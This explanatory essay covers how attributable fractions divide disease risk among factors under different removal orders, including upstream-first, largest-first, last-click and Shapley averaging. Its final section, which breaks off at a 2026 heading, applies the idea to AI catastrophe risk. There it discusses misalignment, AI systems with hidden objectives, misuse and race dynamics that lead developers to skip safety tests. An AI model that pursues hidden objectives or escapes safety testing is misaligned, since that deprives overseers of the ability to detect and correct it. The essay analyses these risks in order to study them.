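To remove inactivity, their program makes everybody active and then draws new values for blood pressure, lipids and waist-to-hip ratio from the fitted models. It uses those values to draw new ones for diabetes and heart conditions, and finally for stroke. The next removal starts from this simulated population. If blood pressure is next, the program gives everybody normal blood pressure and redraws only the variables that blood pressure can affect.

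A single regression cannot estimate the full effects of both heart conditions and diet on stroke. To estimate the effect of heart conditions, it has to adjust for blood pressure, which affects both heart conditions and stroke. But diet affects stroke partly through blood pressure, so the same adjustment leaves out some of the benefit of a better diet.

Ferguson and colleagues drew 10,000 of the 3,628,800 possible orders at random and ran the simulation for each. They then repeated the analysis with a model in which every factor affects stroke directly and none affects another. The joint fraction was 88.6% in both. This is to be expected, because once all ten factors are at their reference levels, none of them can still be raised or lowered by the others. The average shares did differ:

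| Factor | Factors affect one another | Direct effects only |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Blood lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Inactivity's share of the risk rises the most in the fuller model, since exercise also improves blood pressure and waist-to-hip ratio. The share for high blood pressure falls slightly because blood pressure depends partly on activity and diet.

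The averages understate how much the choice of model matters. If inactivity is removed last, the other nine factors are already at their reference levels and only inactivity's direct effect remains, so the two models should agree. The three-point gap in the averages must therefore come from earlier positions. Ferguson and colleagues found that the models differed most prominently in inactivity's share when it was removed first. For alcohol, the direct-effects model gave higher shares in the first three positions. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a wrong causal model affects averages less than single shares because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

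Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Sampling the orders and simulating the population gave each average a standard error of 0.16 to 0.20 points. That error could easily explain the 0.3-point gap for alcohol, but the three-point gap for inactivity is far too large. The standard errors also leave out the uncertainty from sampling patients. To measure that, Ferguson and colleagues would have had to repeat the whole procedure on resampled data.

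They also plotted each factor's share against its position in the order. Each point on these curves is an average over the possible sets of factors removed earlier. A factor removed fifth can follow any of 126 sets of four. Inactivity's share, for example, should be smaller after blood pressure, lipids and waist-to-hip ratio have been removed than after alcohol, stress and diabetes have. The curves can therefore hide differences between individual orders that are much larger than the differences between positions. In the American survey, hypertension's share depended more on which factors had been removed before it than on whether it was third or fifth.

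### Software since 2024

Researchers no longer need to write such simulations themselves. The graphPAF package, which Ferguson and O’Connell published in 2024, takes a causal graph from the user and estimates joint, sequential and average fractions. It can also resample the participants to calculate confidence intervals, which account for the uncertainty that the 2020 stroke analysis left out.

Exact averages are feasible for up to about ten factors, and the package can sample the orders when there are more. In their 2016 paper, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that a desktop computer would need over three years to calculate exact averages for 25 genetic variants, compared with about two minutes for 1,000 sampled orders.

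Ferguson and O'Connell demonstrate the package on simulated data modelled on INTERSTROKE. Smoking alone has an attributable fraction of 11.3%, high blood pressure alone has 26.9%, and the joint fraction is 37.5%. Each factor's share is 0.7 points lower if it is removed second, compared with 66.7 points lower for smoking and asbestos. When they add diabetes, its average share is 3.9%, but it falls to 2.3% if smoking and high blood pressure are removed first. They explain this by saying that diabetes is causally upstream of the other two, but their own graph puts it downstream. The graph fits the result better, because removing the causes of diabetes first would leave fewer people with it.

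### What the estimates depend on

The researchers in these studies observed people once, without removing any factors, and used a model to predict the effects of removing them in sequence. Sampling more orders makes the averages more precise but doesn't correct mistakes in the model.

The stroke analysis requires that the graph include every common cause of any two variables in it. If an unrecorded illness made people both less active and more likely to have a stroke, the model would attribute its effect to inactivity. This error would also affect the other factors' shares, because the risk left for them depends on the estimate of how much risk removing inactivity would prevent.

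The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. INTERSTROKE's interviewers asked about habits only after the stroke, when some patients, like the drinkers with heart trouble, may already have changed them. Ko and colleagues raise a similar problem for anaemia, which infections can cause but which may also make people more vulnerable to infection. A survey that measures both at once cannot show which caused the other.

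Ko and colleagues also tried the causal-network method on their own data, using several graphs that they considered biologically plausible. The estimated share for iron deficiency was negligible. They suspected that this resulted from unmeasured confounders and their use of simple categories, such as deficient or not deficient. Since iron deficiency is a well-established cause of anaemia, a fault in the model is much more likely than a real absence of effect.

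## Whether upstream causes should be removed first

The stroke model lets each removal change the factors downstream of it, but Ferguson and colleagues chose their removal orders at random. In about half of those orders, high blood pressure is removed before inactivity, even though inactivity is one of its causes. Mason and Tu would exclude such orders. They argue that when one factor leads to another, researchers should remove the upstream factor first and credit the downstream factor only with the additional cases its removal prevents.

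### Mason and Tu's method

Their main example is smoking in pregnancy and low birthweight, with mild intellectual disability as the outcome. Some of the harm caused by low birthweight would not have happened without the smoking, so in their view that part "should be attributed to smoking, not to low birth weight". They model the procedure on hierarchical regression, in which a researcher enters the earliest-acting variables first and credits each later one with the extra variation it explains. For an upstream factor A and a downstream factor B, the procedure is as follows.

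1. Calculate A's ordinary attributable fraction. This includes any harm A does by making B more common.
2. Divide the proportion of people with A who have B by the proportion of people without A who have B.
3. Redraw the table as if A had no effect on B. To do this, divide the number of people with both factors by the ratio from step 2 and move the surplus into the group with A alone. Each group keeps its own risk of disease.
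4. Work out how many cases the redrawn population would lose if people with B had the same risk as people without it. Divide by the original number of cases.

Mason and Tu apply this only to data they constructed. The first population has 2,750 people and 50 cases. The risk is 1% with neither factor, 2% with either one alone and 3% with both, and B is 1.2 times as common among people with A. Removing A first gives A a share of 26.67% and B a share of 18.33%, which add up to the joint fraction of 45%. Removing B first gives B 20% and A 25%. The order changes each share by less than two percentage points here because A makes B only slightly more common and the two factors do not interact.

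In another population, A and B do interact. Mason and Tu attribute 14.29% to A and 29.12% to B, and report the remaining 6.59% separately as the interaction. The two factors' own shares add up to 43.41%, although removing both would prevent 50% of cases. The gap arises because step 4 removes A's effect on how common B is but leaves A itself in place. The fall in risk from removing B after A has gone would therefore be 35.71%, which is B's share plus the interaction, rather than 29.12%.

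The separate interaction term is awkward for factors that strengthen each other. In Mason and Tu's examples, people with both factors have fewer cases than expected from the separate effects (12 instead of 20 in one example), so the interaction is positive. On the smoking and asbestos figures, the same calculation would give 85.1% for smoking, 78.9% for asbestos and −66.7% for the interaction. The first two are the factors' separate fractions, and the third only corrects for double counting.

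The population with the 6.59% interaction also does not match the story about smoking. Mason and Tu's correction factor implies that B is 0.78 times as common among people with A, so A protects against B. Their figures fit a population of 3,250 people with 65 cases, in which A's share would be 14.3% if A were removed first and 23.1% if B were. Removing the upstream factor first can therefore reduce its share.

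In their last example, they simulated two million births, half of them at high altitude, where babies weigh 300 grams less on average. In each half, the death rate is lowest at that half's average weight, so altitude makes babies lighter without raising the overall death rate. With a cut-off of 2,500 grams, low birthweight is 1.54 times as common at high altitude and multiplies the death rate by 3.84. Adjusting conventionally for birthweight gives altitude an odds ratio of 0.86, as if it protected babies. Mason and Tu's method gives 0% for altitude, 28.88% for low birthweight and 7.41% for the interaction, a total of 36.29%. They interpret the 7.41% as the effect of applying one cut-off to two populations with different healthy weights.

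The zero for altitude is correct, but it comes from step 1, which is an ordinary attributable fraction. Any method that let altitude change birthweight would show that removing altitude alone saves nobody. The example is a good reason to count indirect effects, but no reason to put altitude first in a removal order.

### A causal chain in both orders

A simpler chain separates the two issues. Suppose that all 1,000 people in a population have A, which raises the prevalence of B from 20% to 50% and does no other harm. The risk of disease is 10% with B and 1% without it. There are 55 cases, 50 among the 500 people with B and 5 among the 500 without it. Without A, 200 people would have B, and there would be 28 cases. Without B, there would be 10 cases, whether or not A was present.

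| Factor | A removed first | B removed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (upstream) | 49.1% | 0% | 24.5% |
| B (downstream) | 32.7% | 81.8% | 57.3% |
| Total | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The two orders attribute 27 cases to different causes. These people would not have had B without A, and would not have fallen ill without B. Like the forty shared cases among the hundred patients, these cases are attributed to whichever cause is removed first.

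If a calculation held B's prevalence fixed, A's share would be zero in either order. Mason and Tu are right to object to that, because preventing A would roughly halve the number of cases. But a researcher can account for A's effect on B without removing A first. The table includes that effect in both orders, and A's share is still zero when B is removed first.

Under Ferguson and colleagues' definitions, a researcher with a causal graph and a model that fits it can estimate the risk with any set of factors absent, and so can calculate the shares in any order. Their own illustration removes high blood pressure first and smoking second, although smoking is upstream of blood pressure in their stroke graph. The graph determines how much the risk falls at each step once someone has chosen an order, but it does not determine the order itself.

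The question someone wants to answer can justify the choice of order. Removing A, the upstream cause, first suits an investigator who asks what started the outbreak, while removing B first suits a doctor who asks what would still stop it, since the patients already have A and it may be too late to change that. Removing A first is also useful to a planner who expects A to disappear anyway and wants to know how much a programme against B would then add. If A stays, the planner's figure of 32.7% for B is far too low, because removing B would prevent 81.8% of cases.

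Measuring how much of A's harm passes through B does not require a removal order. O'Connell and Ferguson (2022), in *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions*, measure how much disease would fall if the mediating factor became as common as it would be without the upstream one. In the chain, B's prevalence would fall from 50% to 20%, giving a pathway-specific fraction of 49.1%, which is all of A's effect. This overlaps with B's own attributable fraction of 81.8%, so adding the two would count some cases twice.

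### What the causal direction leaves undecided

The upstream rule often leaves more than one possible order. The stroke graph has five behaviours, three physiological factors and two early diseases, with no arrows between factors in the same stage. Removing upstream causes first cuts the 3,628,800 possible orders to 5! × 3! × 2! = 1,440, and smoking can still be removed anywhere from first to fifth.

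Factors in a feedback loop are harder to order, because neither is upstream of the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, each of which worsens the other. A researcher could restore an order by treating the same condition at different ages as separate factors, so that obesity at 40 comes before sleep apnoea at 45 and obesity at 50 comes after it. Obesity would then have two shares, neither of which would be the effect of removing obesity altogether.

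The search for an upstream cause also has to stop somewhere. Suppose that A, in the chain above, exists only because of a third factor, C, which has no other effect. Removing the causes in order from the furthest upstream now attributes 49.1% to C, nothing to A and 32.7% to B. The 27 cases that were credited to A instead of B are now credited to C, and they could in turn be credited to a cause of C.

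The researcher decides where the causal chain begins, sometimes by calling a variable a confounder. Mason and Tu suggest entering socioeconomic status in the first step to adjust for confounding. But if poverty leads some women to smoke, it is also upstream of smoking, and by their own argument it should be credited with the harm that smoking then causes. Ferguson and colleagues likewise adjust for the education of participants and their parents but never remove it. If they had counted education as an eleventh factor and removed upstream causes first, it would have come before the other ten. The chain could begin at the earliest cause that somebody can change, which seems sensible, but the starting point would then depend on who is acting, since a midwife and a finance minister can change different causes.

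### Averaging only over causal orders

A compromise is to average only over the orders that remove causes before their effects. The idea comes from research on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's earnings by letting the players join one at a time, crediting each with the increase they bring, and averaging over all possible orders. The average attributable fraction applies the same formula to falls in risk. Machine-learning researchers apply it to predictions, with the model's input variables as the players.

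Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others. If v is the value of a set of inputs and w is the weight of an order, then

credit for i = sum over all orders of w × [v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before it)]

The credits add up to the same total in every order, so their weighted averages do too, as long as the weights sum to one. An unequal weighting gives up only symmetry, the rule that two inputs should get equal credit if they add the same amount to every set. Frye and colleagues think this rule is sometimes wrong. If one input completely determines another, the two may carry the same information, and a researcher might reasonably want to credit only the cause.

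The root-cause-first version gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The nearest-cause-first version instead gives equal weight to the orders in which effects come before their known causes. In the chain of A and B, each version allows only one order, so the two versions reproduce the first two columns of the table. With the stroke factors, the root-cause-first version would average over the 1,440 permitted orders. This version doesn't need a complete causal graph, because inputs whose causal relation is unknown can come in either order.

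Frye and colleagues tried the root-cause-first version on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight variables, which included education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share when they averaged over all orders, but the largest share, about 3% of the model's accuracy, when they averaged only over orders that put those four first. Its share rises because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help to predict income.

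Frye and colleagues used a variant of the nearest-cause-first version for a question about discrimination. They invented a university that admits 62% of men and 38% of women, only because more women apply to the more competitive department. With department ahead of gender, gender gets no credit, which is the right answer if choice of department is a fair reason for the difference. In a second invented data set, men also benefit from unrecorded referrals, and gender gets some credit. Gender is upstream of department in both data sets, so the root-cause-first version would have given it credit even at the fair university. Frye and colleagues chose the order to suit their question, and used the causal direction only to identify which order was nearest-cause-first and which was root-cause-first.

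Frye and colleagues' analysis of brain recordings shows how mistaking early inputs for root causes can mislead. Each recording is an arbitrary one-second snapshot, taken either during a seizure or outside one, so no moment in it is systematically more informative than another. When they took the 178 time steps in sequence, the credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25. They present this as a sparser explanation, and it does suggest that a shorter recording would be enough to detect a seizure. But it doesn't show where the seizure started, since the first steps get the credit only because they come first.

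### Replies and later work

Heskes and colleagues reply that restricting the orders is unnecessary. They keep all the orders but calculate each step as an intervention, so that setting an upstream variable also changes those downstream of it. Ferguson and colleagues do much the same for attributable fractions, which produces the average column in the table for the chain. Heskes and colleagues compare two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when it was about 13°C in Washington and their model predicted just over 6,000 bicycle rentals for each. The restricted average attributes both predictions mainly to the season, while theirs attributes them to both season and temperature. They accept that the better explanation may depend on the context, and that the restricted version may be preferable when there is a clear order in time.

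They also found that the restricted version can change abruptly for no good reason. For example, suppose a model has two unrelated inputs, each equally likely to be on or off, and its output is 1 when exactly one of them is on. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. If the researcher adds an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second, the first input's credit drops to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2, even though the data and the predictions are the same as before.

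This problem carries over to attributable fractions. Averaged over both orders, smoking's share of the lung cancer risk among the doubly exposed workers is 51.8%. If smokers turn out to be very slightly more likely to take jobs with asbestos, smoking is upstream and its share rises to about 85%. If asbestos workers are instead very slightly more likely to take up smoking, smoking's share falls to about 18%. A researcher could ignore arrows below some minimum strength, but the shares would then jump at that minimum, and the data would give no basis for choosing it.

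A better argument for starting upstream applies when a researcher can use only observed associations. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it could explain a high reading without diabetes. This mistake arises only when the reading comes before breakfast in the order. If breakfast, the upstream variable, comes first, it correctly gets no credit. Martin and Haufe also give breakfast no credit, but without restricting the order, by treating the other variables as if someone had set them. Starting upstream can therefore protect against a faulty estimate, but a researcher who can estimate interventions does not need that protection.

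Starting upstream also takes less computation than averaging over all orders. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the two approaches for explaining why an outcome differs between two samples. With K explanatory variables, following one causal path requires K intermediate estimates, while averaging over all orders requires 2^(K+1). The single path needs fewer estimates because it doesn't measure how much a variable's contribution would differ in another order.

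A recent medical study shows how much restricting the orders can change the result. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predicted relapse in 845 people with colorectal cancer. They measured accuracy by the C-index, roughly the proportion of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly (guessing gives 0.5). Their model scored 0.754, and refitting it without genetic data lowered the score by only 0.023. On average over all orders, however, genes contributed 0.130 and tumour stage 0.091. When van de Wiel and colleagues allowed only orders with genes before tumour stage, on the grounds that genes affect the stage, the contribution of genes rose to 0.173 and that of tumour stage fell to 0.062.

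They warn against interpreting either set of figures as causal without further assumptions. The figures measure contributions to a prediction, not relapses prevented, and a gene's activity can help predict relapse even if changing it would prevent none.

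## Whether the largest, easiest or latest factor should be removed first

Other rules for choosing a removal order don't depend on which factor causes which. A health department might start with the factor that does the most harm or the one that is easiest to remove. Advertisers often credit a sale to whichever advertisement came last.

### The largest factor first

Mason and Tu report that Eide and Gefeller recommended starting with the factor that has the largest individual attributable fraction. In the Norwegian cough survey this was smoking, at 41.2%. Smoking and occupational exposure had a joint fraction of 51.2%, so removing smoking first leaves 10.0% for occupational exposure. Eide and Gefeller may not have meant this as a general rule. Their 1995 paper is part of Eide's thesis, *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, and in his summary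 of the thesis Eide mentions removing factors "in different orderings" without preferring any. He lists separate uses for attributable fractions in epidemiology, health policy and liability law, and there is no obvious reason why one order should suit them all.

A good argument for removing the largest factor first in prevention is that a department cannot be sure of reaching the second factor on its list, because programmes run out of money and governments change. If it starts with the largest, it will at least have prevented as many cases as any single removal could.

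The rule of removing the largest factor first can apply only to factors that can be removed. In the American survey of cardiovascular disease, Rückinger and colleagues estimated separate fractions of 59.3% for being 60 or over, 36.2% for hypertension and 27.1% for smoking. Age can't be removed, so a department following the rule would have to start with hypertension.

Removing the largest factor first can also lead to a worse plan when the department can afford two programmes. Suppose that 100 people have a disease. Removing A alone would prevent 40 cases, and removing either B or C alone would prevent 35. Removing A and either B or C would prevent 50, but removing B and C would prevent 70. A department that starts with A prevents only 10 more cases with its second programme, and 20 fewer in total than if it had removed B and C.

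These numbers are possible if the cases break down as follows:

- 10 needed all three factors
- 15 needed A and B, and another 15 needed A and C
- 10 were due to B alone, and another 10 to C alone
- 10 would have occurred with either B or C
- 30 would have occurred without any of the factors

All 40 cases that needed A also needed B or C. Removing B and C therefore prevents those 40 and 30 others, and removing A as well would prevent no more cases.

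The rule's worst possible result depends on the 10 cases for which either B or C was enough. Without such cases, a department that always chooses the largest further fall will prevent at least three-quarters of the cases that removing the best pair would prevent. This is because the best pair can prevent at most twice as many cases as the best single factor, so the first removal prevents at least half as many as the best pair. Removing one member of that pair would then make up at least half of any remaining shortfall, and the department's second choice must do at least as well.

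When some cases would occur with either of two factors, removing the largest factor first guarantees no minimum share of the cases that could be prevented. Suppose 90 cases would occur with either B or C, and five are due to A alone. Neither B nor C has any attributable fraction of its own, so a department that removes the largest factor first would start with A and prevent five cases. Its second programme would prevent none, although removing B and C together would have prevented 90.

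Removing the largest factor first also exaggerates small differences when people use it to divide responsibility. Among workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the separate fractions were 85.1% for smoking and 78.9% for asbestos. Smoking is therefore removed first and gets 85.1%, which leaves 12.2% for asbestos. If the lung cancer risk with asbestos alone had been 0.96% instead of 0.67%, asbestos would have had the slightly larger fraction, and the shares would have been 78.9% for asbestos and 18.4% for smoking. About three more cancers per thousand workers exposed only to asbestos would thus reverse the order, and a small study could easily be wrong by that much.

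### The easiest factor first

A department that starts with the easiest factor may be following the order in which programmes will actually happen, since easy programmes tend to go ahead before difficult ones. If the sequence is known, the department can use sequential fractions to forecast what each step will add, which is the practical use Ferguson and O'Connell suggest for them. In the three-factor example, suppose a programme against B is already funded. A programme against A would then prevent 15 more cases and one against C would prevent 35, so C should come next, even though A has the largest individual fraction.

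How easy a factor is to remove matters here only because it helps predict the order in which factors will be removed. If the government bans C next year for some unrelated reason, the forecast should start with C, even if the ban was hard to pass.

A forecast also needs realistic steps. Rowe and colleagues objected both to eliminating one factor completely and to holding the others constant. The stroke simulation by Ferguson and colleagues doesn't hold the other factors constant, but it still removes each factor from everybody.

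Assuming complete removal can make a forecast badly wrong. For the workers with both exposures, asbestos accounts for 12.2% of the original risk once smoking is removed completely, as if none of them had ever smoked. Suppose instead that a smoking programme lowers the risk of a random half of them to that of people who never smoked, while the other half still smoke.

1. The average risk falls from 4.51% to 2.59%, halfway to the 0.67% that a complete success would bring. This is 42.6% of the original risk.
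2. Removing asbestos then lowers the risk to 0.95% for the smokers and 0.12% for the others, an average of 0.535%. This prevents a further 45.6% of the original risk.

A planner who assumed complete success against smoking would underestimate the value of the asbestos programme almost fourfold.

The easiest-first rule does not measure causal importance. Doctors prevent the disability caused by phenylketonuria with a special diet because they cannot easily change the gene, so the rule puts diet first and attributes 100% of the disability to it. If a cheap gene therapy became available, the rule would put the gene first and attribute 100% to the gene instead, even though the disease would work exactly as it does now.

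### The latest factor first

Many advertisers use a "last-click" rule, which credits a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked on. Luo and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a display advertisement, later clicks on a search advertisement, and then buys. The search advertisement gets all the credit, even though display advertisements can make people more responsive to later search advertisements.

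The rule is attractive because it needs only a record of clicks. To find out what the customer would have done without the advertisement, the company would have to run an experiment or build a model.

Last-click credit can assign more sales to the latest advertisement than removing it first would. Suppose that, of 100 sales, 30 needed only the display advertisement, 20 needed only the search advertisement, 40 needed both, and 10 would have happened anyway. Removing the search advertisement first attributes 60 sales to it, and removing it second attributes 20. If every buyer clicked the search advertisement last, last-click credit gives it all 100, including the 10 that would have happened anyway. A company that pays by last click therefore gives agencies a financial incentive to show advertisements to people who were already about to buy.

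Removing the latest factor first is easier to defend when the earlier ones have already had their effect. A factory manager who hires lifelong smokers cannot change their past but can still keep them away from asbestos. For that decision, asbestos should be removed first, which gives it a share of 78.9%. This order suits the manager's position, but a doctor who met the same people before they started smoking could have prevented 85.1% of the risk by keeping them from smoking. Often no factor is clearly the latest, because people may smoke and work with asbestos over the same thirty years.

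The law can also place the whole burden on one of several contributors, not necessarily the last. In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a worker with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, which she had inhaled both at work and from the general environment. According to Luo and colleagues, the two exposures together gave her about 1.18 times the risk of the environmental exposure alone. On that figure, removing the workplace exposure would have prevented 0.18/1.18, or about 15%, of her risk.

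A common legal test requires a relative risk above two, because the attributable fraction is then above 50%, which suggests that the disease would probably not have occurred without the exposure. (Greenland and Robins' leukaemia example shows why the attributable fraction can understate how often an exposure contributed.) The exposure for which the employer was responsible fell far short of this test, but the court held the employer fully liable because it had "materially increased the risk".

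Luo and colleagues describe this as assigning full responsibility to the exposure at work. The employer did have to pay in full, but the court did not find that work had caused the whole disease. Under the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for a person's mesothelioma was already liable for all the damage. The exposures had also overlapped in time, so the employer's liability did not depend on its exposure coming last. A 15% share may be a sound estimate of what removing the exposure would achieve, but the law can still have good reasons to make the employer pay everything, such as sparing victims from having to prove which fibres caused the tumour.

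### Every factor last

One way to avoid choosing an order is to treat each factor as if it were removed last. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, call the result the directly attributable fraction. They subtract it from the ordinary attributable fraction and call the difference the confounded fraction, because one could equally attribute those cases to the other factors.

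Fuchs and Berger, like Mason and Tu, take their model from regression. Mason and Tu credit an early variable with everything it explains by itself, while Fuchs and Berger credit a variable only with what it explains after all the others are accounted for. For the workers exposed to both factors, the directly attributable fraction is 18.4% for smoking and 12.2% for asbestos, and the confounded fraction is 66.7% for each.

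The directly attributable fraction is a cautious measure of a factor's effect in the absence of the others, and calculating it doesn't require choosing an order of removal. It is a poor basis for dividing costs. Fuchs and Berger mention lawsuits in which American states and health insurers sought medical expenses from manufacturers and calculated their claims by multiplying those expenses by attributable fractions. If the tobacco and asbestos companies each paid their ordinary fraction for these workers, together they would pay 164% of the bill. If each paid its directly attributable fraction, together they would pay 30.6%, leaving two-thirds of the bill unpaid even though removing both exposures would have prevented those cases. For phenylketonuria, the gene and the diet would each have a directly attributable fraction of zero.

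The name "confounded fraction" can also mislead. In Luo and colleagues' invented data, where asbestos alone carried a risk of 4.00%, smoking's share was 11.3% if it was removed first and 18.4% if it was removed last. Its confounded fraction would be −7.1%, but a proportion of cases attributable to something else cannot be negative.

### Averaging over every order

The average attributable fraction avoids the missing two-thirds, since the averages always add up to the joint fraction. Ferguson and O'Connell call it the "most convincing" way of dividing a joint fraction among its factors. Their preference is reasonable when the task is to divide a fixed total and there is no reason to favor one factor over another. If two factors were both necessary for a case, attributing it to only one of them needs a justification, and an even split at least treats them alike.

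The average can also describe an actual situation, at least for two factors. In the half-successful smoking programme, removing asbestos prevented 45.6% of the original risk, which equals its average share. The two match because, when one factor has been removed for a random half of the people, removing the other has its second-place effect in that half and its first-place effect in the rest. With more factors, the average is the mean effect of removing a factor at every level of coverage of the others, from nobody to everybody.

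Fuchs and Berger accept that averages may be suitable for sharing out responsibility, but not for measuring what one exposure does. Borrowing a phrase from the statistician Pratt, they say that averaging tries to "divide the indivisible". In the three-factor example, the average leads to a different ranking from the separate fractions:

| Factor | Cases prevented if removed first | Average over all orders | Cases prevented if removed last |
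|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18.3 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 25.8 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 25.8 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 70 | 40 |

B and C have higher averages than A, and they are the right choice for a department that can afford two programmes. If the department can afford only one, it should choose A, even though A has the lowest average. The averages alone are therefore not enough to decide which programme to fund.

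Another objection is that the average includes orders nobody could carry out. In the American survey, age or male sex comes before smoking in two-thirds of the possible orders, so most of the calculations behind smoking's average of 11.4% describe a population with nobody over 60, or with no men. The averages for the five factors that a person or a doctor might change add up to 49.6%, but removing all five from the real population would prevent 70.4% of the cases. Averaging assigns the other 20.8 percentage points to age and sex.

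Researchers can avoid this by always leaving age and sex until last and averaging over the orders of the other five factors. The five averages would then add up to 70.4%. But researchers who exclude impossible orders must also decide how much weight to give unlikely ones. Equal weights are a poor choice for a planner who knows which programme will probably come first. If there is an 80% chance that smoking is removed before asbestos, smoking's expected share is 0.8 × 85.1% + 0.2 × 18.4%, or 71.8%, compared with 51.8% if the two orders are weighted equally.

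### Which question each rule answers

For the workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, each rule gives a defensible share for asbestos if the question is the right one:

| Question | Rule | Share for asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| If only one factor can go, which one prevents most? | Put each factor first and choose the largest | 78.9%, so choose smoking at 85.1% |
| What will an asbestos ban add after a fully successful smoking programme? | Follow the expected sequence | 12.2% |
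| What can an employer still prevent among people who already smoke? | Put the latest factor first | 78.9% |
| How much harm would asbestos still do if nobody smoked? | Put asbestos last | 12.2% |
| How should two parties with equal claims divide the cost? | Average over both orders | 45.6% |

The upstream rule suits questions about what started the harm. A department choosing a combination of programmes should compare the joint fractions of the combinations it can afford, and it needs no shares to do this. In the three-factor example, this comparison would have led it to choose B and C.

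## Evidence on how misalignment, misuse and racing affect one another

Nobody has rates for AI catastrophes like the disease rates for smoking and asbestos, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The evidence on how misalignment, misuse and racing affect one another consists of arguments, expert estimates and a few incidents that fell far short of catastrophe.

### Why racing might raise the other risks

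*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (harms that emerge as society comes to depend on AI). It lists racing among "risk amplifiers" rather than as its own category, because the pressure to release systems before testing them properly can make every other risk more likely and more severe. If racing did harm only in this way, its share would be zero whenever it was removed last, because there would be no other risks left for it to amplify.

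An older, formal version of the argument appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. In the model, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

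A simplified race between two teams shows how enmity does this. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by d in capability, and the leader chooses safety s.

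1. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d. This is worth about s − d to it.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it.
3. The follower therefore holds back only if s × (1 − e) is at least s − d, which means that s can be no higher than d/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead lowers that chance to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

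A team with no rival can also take every precaution, so in this model a monopoly is exactly as safe as a race between friendly teams. But the model leaves out misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the concentration of powerful AI in a few hands a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. Ending a race with a single winner might therefore reduce misalignment but increase misuse, while ending it by agreement could reduce both.

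The most detailed recent argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, respond to people who want their own country, usually the United States, to build it first. They give three main reasons why a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit:

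- **Less time for research.** If a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI remains the most advanced for half as long. Safety researchers have half as much time to study it, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one arrives.
- **Less ability to stop.** Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden objectives. A test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer who feels unable to pause.
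- **Less time for society to respond.** Keeping AGI away from malicious people requires laws and institutions, and preventing a war over it may require a treaty. These take time and openness, whereas a race encourages haste and secrecy.

The first two reasons mainly link racing to misalignment, while the third also links it to misuse. Supporters of racing can reasonably reply to the first that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and that those systems may eventually do some of the research, so slower development would also slow alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true of technical work, but they expect a race to draw both people and AI systems away from safety. They also doubt that better machine learning would settle a dispute between China and the United States.

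Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own example shows that greater danger is not enough to make countries stop racing. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, supporters of racing might put the payoff at 2 each, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 1 because of the added risk. With either number, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that one country can influence the other's choice, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

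They add in a footnote that they do not think a race to AGI is currently under way. They count a country or company as racing only if getting to AGI first is the main goal behind its decisions about advanced AI. By that standard, removing racing in 2025 would have prevented no harm, however dangerous a future race might be. But a developer that cuts safety effort by skipping some tests to match a competitor's release date may not count as racing under this definition.

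Racing could also cause a catastrophe without the other two hazards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. They also worry that AI could locate nuclear submarines and missiles well enough to make a first strike tempting. A conventional missile attack on a rival's data centre would not require a misaligned AI or the misuse of one. If such a war is a serious possibility, racing does more than amplify the other hazards, and it still accounts for some of the risk when it is removed last.

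### What developers did in 2026

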